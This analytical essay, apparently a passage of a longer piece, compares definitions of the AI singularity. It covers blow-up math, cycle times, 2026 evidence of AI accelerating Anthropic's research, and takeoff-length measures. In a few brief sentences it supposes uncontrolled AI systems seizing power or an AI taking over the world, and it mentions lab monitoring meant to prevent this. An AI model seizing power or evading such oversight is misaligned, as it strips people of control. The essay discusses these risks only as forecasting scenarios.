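Economists usually assume that progress depends on some fixed power of A. Under that assumption, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord drops the assumption and lets the speed of progress be any function of the current level, f(A). It has to stay positive, so that progress never stops. At level A, a small gain dA takes the time dA/f(A), and adding up these times gives the date of infinity:

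t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If the sum is finite, A reaches infinity at t*. He calls this the blow-up condition.

Counting doublings makes the condition easier to understand. If f(A) = A², each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If f(A) = A·log A, which also grows faster than A, the doubling times still shrink, but only roughly as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and their sum has no upper limit. So A is finite on every date, though it eventually passes every exponential curve. For example, if A goes from 10 to 100 in one period, it reaches 10,000 in the next and 100 million in the one after.

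Growth of this kind could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one learns a little from the others, so that each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of A. Ord concedes that the range of such cases is narrow. Duplicated work, or ideas becoming harder to find, could easily push the process out of that range.

The distinction might hardly matter to someone living through the process. The first thousand terms of 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … add up to only about 7.5, so a process with these doubling times would double a thousand times in the time that steady growth needs for seven or eight doublings. Physical limits would stop it long before the thousandth doubling. The distinction does matter for the definition, because if a singularity requires a date at which growth becomes infinite, this process doesn't contain one.

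### How long each cycle takes

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if a model became slightly better every second and immediately used the improvement. In practice, laboratories train a model, test it and only then use it to work on the next one. Ord calls the time for one such cycle the generation time, and he argues that reaching infinity is impossible unless this time shrinks towards zero.

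Suppose that every cycle takes three months. Only four cycles fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount, so A is finite at the end of the year however large the gains are. The same holds for any later date. Now suppose that the cycles take 3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on, each half as long as the one before. Infinitely many cycles then finish within six months. In the table, the fixed cycles have a large advantage, since each adds A² while each shrinking cycle adds only 1.

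| Cycle | Fixed cycles end at month | Level | Shrinking cycles end at month | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 42 | 5.25 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 1,806 | 5.63 | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | 3,263,442 | 5.81 | 6 |
| All | never | – | 6 | infinite |

In this setting, A reaches infinity only if the cycle times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Larger gains cannot make up for cycles that shrink too slowly. If the nth cycle takes 3/n months, the cycles last 3, 1.5, 1 and 0.75 months and so on, which is too slow a decrease, even though the first two are the same as in the table.

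The speed explosion in which each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last satisfies both conditions. Ord credits a model of this kind to a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff. A real process is unlikely to keep satisfying them. Ord lists improvement cycles that range from seconds for changes to the software around a model, to months for better training, to decades for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. The fastest cycles improve only a small part of the system and would soon stop producing gains. The others probably need some minimum time before an improvement takes effect.

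The minimum could still be short by human standards. Davidson and colleagues point out that fruit flies grow from egg to adult in seven days, and that by a rough calculation two flies could become about 200 in eight. So a stock of small brains can double in roughly a day. They claim only that chip factories could conceivably do the same.

If the generation time has a minimum, the explosion takes a different form. Suppose each cycle makes AI 10% better, the first takes 13 weeks, and each takes half as long as the last until they reach a minimum of one week. At the initial pace, AI would improve by 46% a year. After four cycles, or about 24 weeks, the cycles reach their minimum length, and AI then improves 142-fold a year. Growth is faster than exponential only while the cycles are getting shorter. Ord thinks this is quite plausible, and expects the fast exponential growth to level off later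 at some limit.

In this example, the most natural date for a singularity would be the 24 weeks when the pace changed, though nothing becomes infinite then. Ord warns that the danger does not depend on the shape of the curve. If AI research simply ran ten times as fast, society would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

### A few good months prove little

Suppose a laboratory reports that its models improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Ord calculates that if this pattern continued, the models' performance would follow a curve of the form e^(0.05t²), which grows faster than an exponential but never reaches infinity.

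Whether progress becomes infinite depends on the whole course of the process. Slow progress can later become much faster, or the reverse, so a measurement over a few cycles cannot confirm or rule out an explosion. Ord accepts such measurements as limited evidence. He would also want to know how far laboratories can shorten their cycles, and suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

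If the singularity is defined as an intelligence explosion that has taken hold, it will be hard to date while it is happening. Defining it as the start of recursive self-improvement avoids this problem but requires determining when that process began.

### Technology already improves itself

Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and programmers use programs to write better programs. If that counts as recursive self-improvement, it began long before people worried about it. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, accepts something close to this conclusion. He sees self-improvement as a matter of degree. At one end, the whole world helps improve a technology that in turn aids the effort, and at the other, a single system improves itself with almost no outside help.

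In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) proposes rethinking how superintelligence might emerge in light of current AI systems, since earlier writers had to rely on ideas about human thinking. He expects people to automate one research task after another, so that a body of technology improves at the speed of AI without any single agent having to try to become more intelligent. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he likewise rejects the picture of a "monolithic entity" that modifies itself, and describes specialized tools that take over routine tasks and make new ones feasible. He thinks the early stages of this process are already under way.

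Drexler's account fits how AI companies work much better than the older image of a machine rewriting its own source code alone, but it gives the criterion no natural starting point. Intel's engineers, who use processors to design processors, are also on his scale, near the end where people do most of the thinking. Dating a singularity this way requires choosing a threshold on that scale, and the threshold could be based on several different measures. Davidson and colleagues suggest starting from the moment when a 1% increase in the number of AI workers speeds up AI research by a tenth as much as a 1% increase in the number of human workers, though they say this starting point is arbitrary.

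### The verdicts of 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI companies were already using the term "recursive self-improvement" differently. OpenAI saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in current systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and concluded that "we are not there yet". It also reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had averaged from 2021 to 2025.

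Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He presumably did not mean that AI systems were already building their successors unaided. His co-founder Jack Clark had been more exact earlier. Clark, quoted in Béchard's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, denied that the company had self-improving AI but said it had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy".

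Other assessments that September concerned the strength of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues judged the feedback "not currently strong enough", and Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Amodei could accept both judgements without retracting anything, because a loop can exist and still be too weak to produce runaway improvement.

Anthropic also tried to measure how much of its research AI was doing. It used the research institute Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, AI "leads", which Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains as completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude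 at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, where collaborating means doing large parts of a task under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

These shares are weak evidence of how much faster research has become. If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time at all, and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If all the work on which Claude at least collaborates went twice as fast, research would go 1.8 times as fast. Both calculations treat the shares as shares of working time, which may not be how Anthropic weighted them. A company could therefore report a dramatic rise in its index without its research becoming dramatically faster.

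Anthropic's safety policy has a separate threshold for the pace of improvement. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes it as two conditions. Capabilities must be improving, or the company must expect them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research must be a plausible explanation. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the version it kept private was less certain. The central estimate there was just under 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

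### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In November, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Its staff had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews with employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main result was that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times.

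One main piece of evidence is an index of capabilities based on benchmark scores. After October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models rose at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included the models of all developers, the figure was only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration may also be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and that messier work may not have sped up as much.

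METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. People remained in control of the research and used AI mostly as an assistant. Those who worked with the best internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive.

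If AI accounts for 80% of the rise in the pace of progress from 1 to 1.9, it multiplied that pace by about 1.7. Taken at face value, the twelvefold gain in productivity means that twelve times the labour made progress 1.7 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of only about 0.2. The loop would then accelerate only if β were even smaller. But people can easily misjudge their own productivity, these ratings came partly from informal polls, and research also needs computing power, which faster researchers do not supply. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress.

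Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold depends on how one reads the policy. If the whole acceleration counts once AI is its plausible main cause, 1.9 is close enough to 2, given the width of the interval. If only the part that AI caused counts, 1.7 falls short. Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, though it agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from them were low.

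Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by arguing that the details would show competitors how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry, adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at publicly released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only with models that the company has kept to itself, so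 the people running the loop hold the best evidence of when it started.

By this point at least six different lines were in use.

| Where the line lies | Who draws it there | Crossed by November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps with any part of AI research | Ord, in his broad use of the term | Yes, years ago |
| AI improves parts of its successor, with growing autonomy | Clark, and apparently Amodei | Yes, though Clark would not call it self-improving AI |
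| AI leads some share of the research | Anthropic's index, which names no particular share | 26% in August |
| AI doubles the pace of progress | Anthropic's safety policy | Disputed |
| The feedback is strong enough | Cunningham and colleagues | No, in their judgement of September |
| AI builds its successor without people | Anthropic, in June | No |

The threshold at twice the old pace is as arbitrary as the others, since nothing special happens between 1.9 and 2.1. Like a speed limit, it is still useful because duties depend on it. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time Anthropic reaches this threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

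None of the six lines requires a mind more intelligent than any human. Many AI systems working around the clock, each about as good as the engineers it replaced, could cross even the strictest line by designing and training the next model together. If that model were cheaper to run but no more intelligent, the company would have achieved full recursive self-improvement without meeting the greater-mind criterion.

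## Measuring the length of the transition instead of its moment

Anthropic might double its pace of research a few months or several years before any AI system builds its successor alone. The length of that gap may matter more than the date of either event to people who have to prepare. Some writers therefore ask how long the takeoff lasts instead of when the singularity happens.

Matthew Barnett compiled his list of takeoff definitions because people who argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff often meant different things by those words. His list includes measures by Bostrom and Baumann, and one based on the work of Katja Grace, who writes for AI Impacts. Tom Davidson later proposed another measure.

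| Measure | Start | End | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | A machine has roughly human-level general intelligence | A machine's intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined | Clock time |
| Baumann | Autonomous AI contributes 10% of the economy | It contributes 90% | Physical, economic or political time |
| Davidson | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | It could readily automate all of them | Clock time |
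| Grace | The level that the past trend predicts | The level that a new advance actually reaches | Years of past progress |

Grace's measure gives the size of a jump, so it is not strictly an interval. It belongs with the others because it is also meant to show how sudden the change is without anyone having to decide when a machine became more intelligent than people.

### From human level to superintelligence

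Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. These categories leave out takeoffs that last a few weeks. The labels reflect what people could do in the time available. Over several decades, governments could pass laws and engineers could test each system before building the next, but in a few hours people could only carry out plans they had already made. Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group discussion of the relevant chapter of his book.

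The crossover lies between his two thresholds and is the point after which a system's own work drives most of its further improvement. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google to show how far an ordinary company is from this point. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches. They save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement comes only about 1.0005 times as fast.

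The crossover might be a better starting point than human-level intelligence, since Bostrom's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on the crossover. A machine could reach it while still worse than people at many things. A machine could also match people at everything and still contribute less to its own improvement than the thousands of engineers working on it.

### AI's share of the economy

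Baumann wants a measure that works whether powerful AI is a single machine or many systems spread across the economy. He proposes the time it takes for autonomous AI systems to go from 10% to 90% of economic activity. Ordinary software doesn't count, because the systems have to make their own decisions. He also suggests comparing the time from 10% to 50% with the time from 50% to 90%, which shows whether the change is speeding up.

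Clock time may be the wrong unit if everything else is also moving faster. Baumann's alternative, economic time, counts how much the world economy grows during the transition. The economy now doubles about every 20 years, so each doubling counts as 20 economic years:

economic years = 20 × log₂(output at the end ÷ output at the start)

If output quadruples during the transition, 40 economic years have passed, even if only five calendar years have. The formula isn't useful when output stays the same or falls.

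Political time measures change in the relative power of people, institutions and values. Ten political years contain ten times as much of this change as an average year does today. Nobody has a unit for such change. Baumann also points out that if power shifts back and forth at random, the overall change grows only with the square root of time, so ten times an average year's change would take a hundred years at today's pace.

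Baumann thinks a takeoff might well be short in calendar time and yet much longer in economic or political years. But a parliament that passes one law a year would gain little from the extra economic years unless its own work also sped up. An economic collapse could instead bring much political change with no growth.

### From a fifth of the tasks to all of them

In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%. Cognitive tasks include everything the brain does at work, such as a plumber deciding how to fix a leak, but not physical actions like turning the wrench.

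Each task's weight is its share of all the money people earned from work in 2020. AI could "readily" perform a task if companies would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year by making it a priority. Automating the task also requires enough computing power to run enough copies of the AI to replace everyone who does it.

Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. A single success, such as automated driving, might be enough to reach 5%, and AI might already be transforming the world by 50%. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it goes to workers, so automating 20% of their tasks would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

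Davidson estimates the length of the interval from how much more effective compute it takes to train AI for all the tasks than for the first 20%, and how fast effective compute grows. His best guess is that it takes 10,000 times as much, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seems plausible to him. If effective compute grows about threefold a year, the 10,000-fold increase takes 8 years. If AI also speeds up its own development, it takes about 5. The median over many combinations of assumptions is about 3 years. Davidson's own median is also 3 years, but he gives a 10% chance that the interval lasts less than about four months and a 10% chance that it lasts more than 20 years.

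This interval ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. Davidson chose the earlier period because he thinks the more important disagreement is about the time between AI that already has a huge impact and human-level AI. He guesses that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would take less than a year. If he is right about both periods, measuring from human-level AI leaves out most of the transition.

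The full *Takeoff speeds report* separates the takeoff of AI's capabilities from the takeoff of its impact. Capabilities could rise fast and impact slowly if regulation limited AI's use. The reverse could happen if companies adopted more advanced systems with less delay. In an extreme case, regulation would prevent almost all economic impact until uncontrolled AI systems seized power.

Davidson thinks impact probably matters more than capabilities, but he trusts his capability forecasts more because they need fewer assumptions about laws, equipment and how companies adapt. He also admits that his capability measures are harder to track, and that some may reflect his economic model more than the real world.

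### Jumps ahead of the trend

Grace asks whether an advance pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend. The size of the jump is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of the best chess programs, whose rating jumped in 2007 by a little over five years' worth of progress.

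AI Impacts had verified only about five technological jumps worth more than ten years of progress, though it knew of other likely cases and had not finished looking. It excludes the first appearance of something new. Otherwise, the first scooter of any brand would count as infinitely many years of progress, because it takes the number of such scooters from zero to one.

The measure helps judge whether one group could suddenly gain enormous power. If progress follows its trend, rivals are likely to have systems nearly as good as the leader's. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, thinks a small group or an AI could take over the world without a sudden jump in progress, but that this is less likely.

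A takeoff without jumps can still be very fast. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* tries to separate fast progress from discontinuous progress because people often confuse the two. AI Impacts notes that even an intelligence explosion is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step may be only slightly faster than the last. It might still feel like one to people living through it.

The result also depends on which period we extrapolate from. Barnett observes that progress between 1800 and 1900 was much faster than someone would have predicted by extrapolating from the previous century. We could call this a jump, or say that the Industrial Revolution gradually changed the trend. AI Impacts relies on judgement to decide how to extend a trend, so two careful people could disagree about whether a jump occurred.

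### One history measured in four ways

A hypothetical timeline shows how much the measures can differ. In 2040, AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. It keeps improving, but for years it can't tell which research projects are worth pursuing. On 1 March 2048, a company fixes this last weakness. Its system, which has long been far better than people at most intellectual tasks, now at least matches them at every one. By 7 March, the company has installed the new version on all its computers, and the copies working together vastly exceed humanity's combined intelligence.

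The law still requires people to make most decisions in medicine, finance and government, so AI's share of the economy grows slowly, from 10% in 2045 to 50% in 2059 and 90% in 2067. World output grows eightfold over the same period.

To apply Grace's test, suppose a general index of AI ability has been rising by 10 points a year and the new version adds 2 points at once. Suppose also that scores on a separate test of research judgement have been rising by 1 point a year and the new version adds 12.

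| Measure | Result | How sudden is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 6 days | Fast |
| Davidson | 8 years | Slower than his median of 3 years |
| Baumann, physical time | 22 years | Slow by Bostrom's labels |
| Baumann, economic time | 60 years | Slower still |
| Grace, general index | About 10 weeks of past progress | No significant jump |
| Grace, research judgement | 12 years of past progress | A rare, large jump |

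The general index barely moves because the company's computers were already running a version that was just as good at almost everything. Bostrom's takeoff is fast for a related reason. Human-level AI comes late, as Baumann argues, so the system needs little further improvement to count as superintelligent.

Bostrom's measure suits a government that wants to know whether it could react between the first human-level machine and superintelligence, and by that measure it could not. A measure more like Baumann's is more useful to a worker who wants to know how long she has to change careers. It shows a change spread over two decades and faster in the second half, with the share taking 14 years to go from 10% to 50% and 8 more to reach 90%. Under Barnett's definition, this whole history counts as "no takeoff" if output never grows by 30% in a year.

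### Two thresholds can be worse than one

An interval has two ends, so people can disagree about two thresholds instead of one. Sometimes this doesn't affect the length. If one economist defines autonomous AI more strictly than another, and this moves both of her dates three years later, she still gets 22 years. But a change that moves only one end can alter the length greatly.

Bostrom's measure is especially sensitive to this because it starts from "roughly" human-level AI. A reasonable person might disregard the machine's trouble with choosing research projects and say that it reached the human level in 2046, which would turn a six-day takeoff into a two-year one. By Bostrom's labels, the takeoff would then be moderate instead of fast, though nothing about the machine has changed. The measure therefore still requires deciding when a machine matches people, and that decision matters more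 when the takeoff is shorter.

The length of the transition would be easier to measure from a starting point that a company could observe directly. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) considers the time from an Automated Coder, a system that can replace an AI project's entire coding staff, to superintelligence. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, gives a 30% chance that this takes less than a year and 60% that it takes less than three.

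The end point is harder to identify. The model defines a superintelligence as a system that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, outperforms the best humans by twice as much as they outperform the median professional. This definition brings back the problem of finding a scale for intelligence, since stretching the top of the scale would make the same machine qualify sooner.

Davidson avoids any general scale of intelligence, but his result depends on the list of tasks and their weights. That list changes over time because people find new work as machines take over the old. In 1700 it would have been mostly farm work. Machines now do most of that work in rich countries, and nobody thinks this took a greater mind. Similarly, AI could automate every task on the 2020 list while people earned their living from tasks that were not on it.

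The word "readily" makes the measure even harder to apply. Nobody can directly observe what companies could do within a year if they made it a priority. We could ask them, but they may not know until they try.

### When AI becomes cheap

Falling prices can hide Baumann's share, although it looks easier to observe. Suppose people earn $10 trillion a year from some kind of work in an economy of $100 trillion. AI takes over the work, its price falls by 94%, and customers buy five times as much of it. They now spend $3 trillion on it, so AI accounts for about 3% of the economy, although it does five times the work that once made up 10%. To keep their spending at $10 trillion, customers would have to buy nearly 17 times as much as before.

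The 94% fall comes from *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), which estimates that the price of using AI, adjusted for quality, has been falling at about that rate each year. The paper also estimates that American spending on computing for AI rose by 142% in 2025, to $219 billion, while AI production adjusted for quality rose by more than 2,000%. The adjustment is uncertain because it relies largely on benchmark scores, which may not reflect economic value. But if the adjustment is even roughly right, AI's share of spending is a poor measure of how fast AI's output is growing.

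National accounts make the share still harder to find. They spread AI across dozens of industries, and when a bank buys AI services, most of that output counts as an input to banking and does not appear separately in the total. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues note that no standard framework connects AI to the core economic statistics. Korinek and McKelvey propose a separate "AI GDP", which treats AI as an economy that trades with the human one. That would make AI easier to track, though statisticians would still have to decide which activities belong to which economy.

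The share of output due to AI is even harder to define when people and machines depend on each other. Suppose output equals the number of people multiplied by the number of AI systems. Ten of each produce 100 units, but either group alone would produce nothing, so there is no good way to divide the credit between them. Baumann thinks people can still judge such contributions reasonably well by intuition. That may be true of a driverless taxi, but it is less convincing for a researcher who discusses every step of her work with an AI system.

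Davidson has another measure that avoids dividing up the credit. It compares the combined output of people and AI with what people would produce without recent AI, and counts the years it takes for the advantage to grow from twofold to tenfold. This handles the example of ten people and ten systems better than a share does, but the output without recent AI can't be observed and has to be estimated.

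The revenue of AI companies is easy to measure but can be misleading. AI Futures Project put the revenue of the leading companies at about $20 billion in late 2025, growing about fourfold a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, by the end of 2031. It would take about 19 months to grow from 10% to 90% of that amount. The project gives such extrapolation some weight but also finds it somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually slowed down.

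### Has the singularity happened?

If the transition is measured as an interval, the question of whether the singularity has happened has three possible answers, because the transition may not have begun, may be under way, or may be over. In the invented history, the transition is over in 2050 by Bostrom's and Davidson's measures but still under way by Baumann's. By the greater-mind criterion, the answer would simply be yes, even though people might still make most of the decisions in some offices.

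The measures also differ on whether the transition has begun as of 2026. Americans spent $219 billion on computing for AI in 2025, less than 1% of US output, so by Baumann's measure it has almost certainly not begun, even allowing for falling prices. By Davidson's measure it might have begun, because AI may be able to do much more than companies currently use it for, and nobody has a reliable figure for the share of tasks it could readily automate.

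Whether the takeoff is fast by Bostrom's measure depends on whether AGI has already arrived, a dispute that measuring the interval was supposed to avoid. If AGI had arrived by February 2026, as Chen and his colleagues argue, then the takeoff is not fast, since no machine surpassed all of humanity within days. Anyone who disagrees with them can say that the transition has not begun.

A completed transition is also not necessarily a singularity. If AI's share of the economy took 300 years to rise from 10% to 90%, few people would call it a singularity, because a singularity is supposed to be sudden. A definition based on an interval therefore needs a maximum length as well as two thresholds. Baumann sets no maximum. Bostrom's labels could supply one, but people could also dispute whether to stop at "fast" or include "moderate".

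For planning, it may be better to choose thresholds that suit the decision someone has to make. Davidson suggests measuring the time from AI that convinces more than 30% of world leaders that it will be transformative to AI that gives whoever controls it a decisive advantage over everyone else. This is the time governments would have to act after they began to take AI seriously. His model can't predict either event directly, and people might recognize the second only after someone had used the advantage.

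Even the end of the economic transition might not settle who holds power. Baumann thinks centuries could pass between the arrival of powerful AI and a lasting balance of power, if there ever is one. If so, a historian who cared mostly about politics might say in 2067, with AI at 90% of the economy, that the important part of the transition had just begun.
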